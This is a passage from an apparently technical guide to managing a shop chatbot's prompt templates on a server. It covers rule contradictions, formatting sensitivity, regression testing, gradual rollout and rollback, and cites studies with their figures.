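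Keeping the instructions first also lets providers reuse their processing of a prompt's opening, if it is identical each time. Tian and colleagues cite an AWS claim that this cuts costs by up to 90%. A developer can keep the long, stable rules at the start and repeat one or two important ones after the passages, if the provider accepts a developer's message there.

### Contradictions and stray formatting

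Template changes can introduce contradictions. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. In one, a developer reduced the requested size of code chunks from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. In another, a developer added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that required chapters of a meaningful length.

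The researchers confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, including misplaced closing tags. The true number may be higher, because they manually checked only the 205 changes that a language model had flagged. Developers added material in 30.1% of the edits and removed it in 8.8%. Prompts therefore tend to grow, and each new rule can conflict with more existing ones.

The shop's own menu could create a contradiction. If a developer adds a rule to the template to keep every answer under 50 words, it conflicts with the menu's sentence "Explain each answer step by step." Neither the template nor the list of styles looks wrong on its own. The server can print every combination of template and style for a developer to read, and a program can check each one for unclosed tags and code blocks.

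A spelling check is also easy to add. Li, Masri and colleagues ran one on 24,800 published prompts and found errors in 55.2% of them (*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, 2025).

### How much does formatting matter?

Early studies found that formatting alone could greatly change a model's accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises work by Sclar and colleagues, who varied details such as spacing and capital letters in prompts with worked examples. Accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points on a Llama 2 model. On GPT-3.5 the largest difference was 56 points, but the median was 6.4. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a shift of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the examples.

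*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still calls this sensitivity well documented, but the largest gaps it cites come from studies published in 2024. Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

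| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters before and after the prompt | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A developer can keep stray characters out of a template. Going by the middle column, this seems to matter most for small models. But customers will still make typos even when the server builds the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the losses may reflect variation between runs. Having Claude reason in writing before answering reduced its average loss under three of the word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

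*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found almost no effect from changing the instructions around a question. Leading models answered 97% to 99% of questions from the US law school entrance exam correctly, whether they received no instructions, an expert persona or a strict format. This suggests that a template's exact wording may have little effect on whether answers are correct, but the exam doesn't test whether a model follows the other rules a shop's template might set, such as those about refunds, tone and when to call a tool.

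Formatting still matters a great deal when a program has to read the reply. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions into five templates, each asking for the answer in a different format. Average accuracy varied by 2.4 points between formats for Qwen 2.5 72B and by 76.3 points for Phi-4, a smaller model. Phi-4 usually wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code block, which the program couldn't parse, so the program could read only 2.8% of its JSON answers. Mehta also cut off replies at 24 tokens, which may have made some formats look worse than they are.

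A simple instruction can make a model's output format more reliable. In tests by Mao and colleagues, adding an instruction to write nothing else raised the share of responses containing only JSON from 40% to 100% for Llama 3 and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. Where the format is essential, Mehta recommends using a provider's structured-output mode, which restricts the tokens that the model can produce.

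### One version for every client

An outdated system prompt in a web page lasts only until the customer reloads the page, but one in a phone app can last for months if the customer doesn't update the app. If both use one template on the server, a new rule takes effect in both with the next question. The app may still need shorter answers than the website, and the server can provide these through the `style` slot.

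A server can also hold duplicate prompts. Tian and colleagues describe a developer who corrects a prompt in one file and misses a copy in another. Li and colleagues found that 10.1% of their prompts were exact duplicates, but most came from large collections meant for people to copy, so the figure is weak evidence about running applications. The shop still has to keep one master copy and make every part of its code load it.

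### Testing a change before release

A prompt change that improves results on one task can worsen them on another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested different prompts on two small models. One task was extracting details from a text as JSON, and the other was answering questions from supplied documents and citing them. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

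| Prompt | Llama 3: extract | Llama 3: cite | Qwen 2.5: extract | Qwen 2.5: cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 19 | 4 | 26 |
| General rules added to the user's message | 2 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 28 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 29 | 16 | 25 | 21 |

The same added rules greatly improved Qwen's extraction and ruined its citations. Avoiding direct conflicts reduced the damage for Qwen but didn't prevent it. Commey ran each case once and checked citations only for markers and expected words, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that extraction and citations moved in opposite directions. A developer who had tested only extraction would have released any of the three new prompts to Qwen's users.

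The shop therefore needs a regression suite, a fixed set of cases to run before each release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the suite whenever the template, model, search ranking or main documents change. The tests can check that the chatbot gives the current returns period, promises no refund and calls the notification tool when a customer asks for a person, but they shouldn't require identical wording.

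Because replies vary, one new failure may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) favours judging groups of similar cases together. If version 12 of the template passes 38 of 40 questions about returns and version 13 passes 29, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. An average over hundreds of questions on every subject could hide the same drop.

A change in the model can break an unchanged template. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude versions on programming tasks. Some versions added explanations to replies that should have contained only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which could reflect a change by the provider or ordinary variation.

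Few projects seem to have tests of this kind. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change, and found usable tests or example inputs in only seven. The change had its intended effect in four of those seven, no visible effect in two and an unintended effect in one. When developers changed a prompt, they mentioned the change in the commit description only 21.9% of the time.

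The code around prompts is also often poorly tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular agent projects. The projects' tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output, with a range of 5% to 93%, and caught about a third of the artificial bugs planted in those lines. Constructing prompts centrally makes testing easier, but developers still have to write the tests.

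### Gradual rollout and rollback

Even a good suite misses some faults, so the shop can give a new template to a few conversations first:

```python
version = 13 if bucket(conversation.id) < 5 else 12
```

The function `bucket` turns each identifier into a number from 0 to 99, so about 5% of conversations get version 13 and each conversation keeps the same version throughout. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day, about 100 use the new template, and a fault that spoils every answer will be obvious within hours.

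A subtle fault takes longer to detect. Suppose version 12 leads to complaints in 1% of conversations and version 13 in 2%. After one day, the shop can expect two complaints about the new version instead of one, which is too small a difference to show a fault. After a week, it can expect 14 instead of seven, which is enough to justify an investigation. By then the fault will have caused about seven extra complaints, compared with 140 if every customer had received version 13 from the start.

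To roll back, the shop changes the version number on its server, and the next question uses the old template. The shop must also revert any code that depends on the new template. For example, if version 13 renamed a field in the model's JSON, the updated parser will fail on replies to version 12.

Rolling back the template doesn't correct wrong answers the chatbot has already given customers. Those answers also stay in the conversation history, so the model may repeat them even with the restored template. The shop can use the template version recorded with each reply to find replies made with the faulty template, then contact the affected customers and leave the wrong answers out of later prompts.

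### What centralisation costs

A faulty prompt on the server can reach every client at once, while one inside a phone app reaches only people who install that update. Slots that raise an error can make this worse, because one wrong setting may stop the chatbot entirely. The server can reduce the risk by keeping the last working template and settings in memory, which also keeps the chatbot running if the prompt store is unavailable. It should alert the developer when it uses this saved copy, since the old returns period may no longer be correct.

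Customers can no longer rewrite the chatbot's instructions, which some may have done for good reasons. Menus, account data and saved requests sent under the user role can replace most of what they lose. A business customer that needs special rules can have a separate template, which the shop reviews and tests as it does its own.

Saved requests need their own share of the token budget. If the server treated them as ordinary history, it would drop them during a long conversation, and a customer who had asked for large measurements in cups would get millilitres. The shop could reserve 200 tokens for saved requests and show customers the limit when they save one.

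Fixed choices cover only what the developer expected. A list of four languages excludes a Welsh speaker whom the model could have answered well. The allowed range for `returns_days` stops at 90, so a genuine one-year guarantee would cause an error. A customer who pastes in a long order confirmation may exceed the message limit even though the question is simple.

Strict validation can also reject requests from the shop's own software. `handle_chat` accepts exactly three fields, so if a new phone app sends a fourth before the server accepts it, every question from that app will fail. The shop should update the server first and keep accepting the old request format while people still use the old app.

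To find rules that are too strict, the shop can count rejections by reason and look at examples. Some unusual but valid requests belong in the regression suite, so that a later change doesn't reject them again. An error message should tell the customer what to change, such as the length of the message. If the limit only protects the budget, the server could offer to accept the order number instead and look up the rest.
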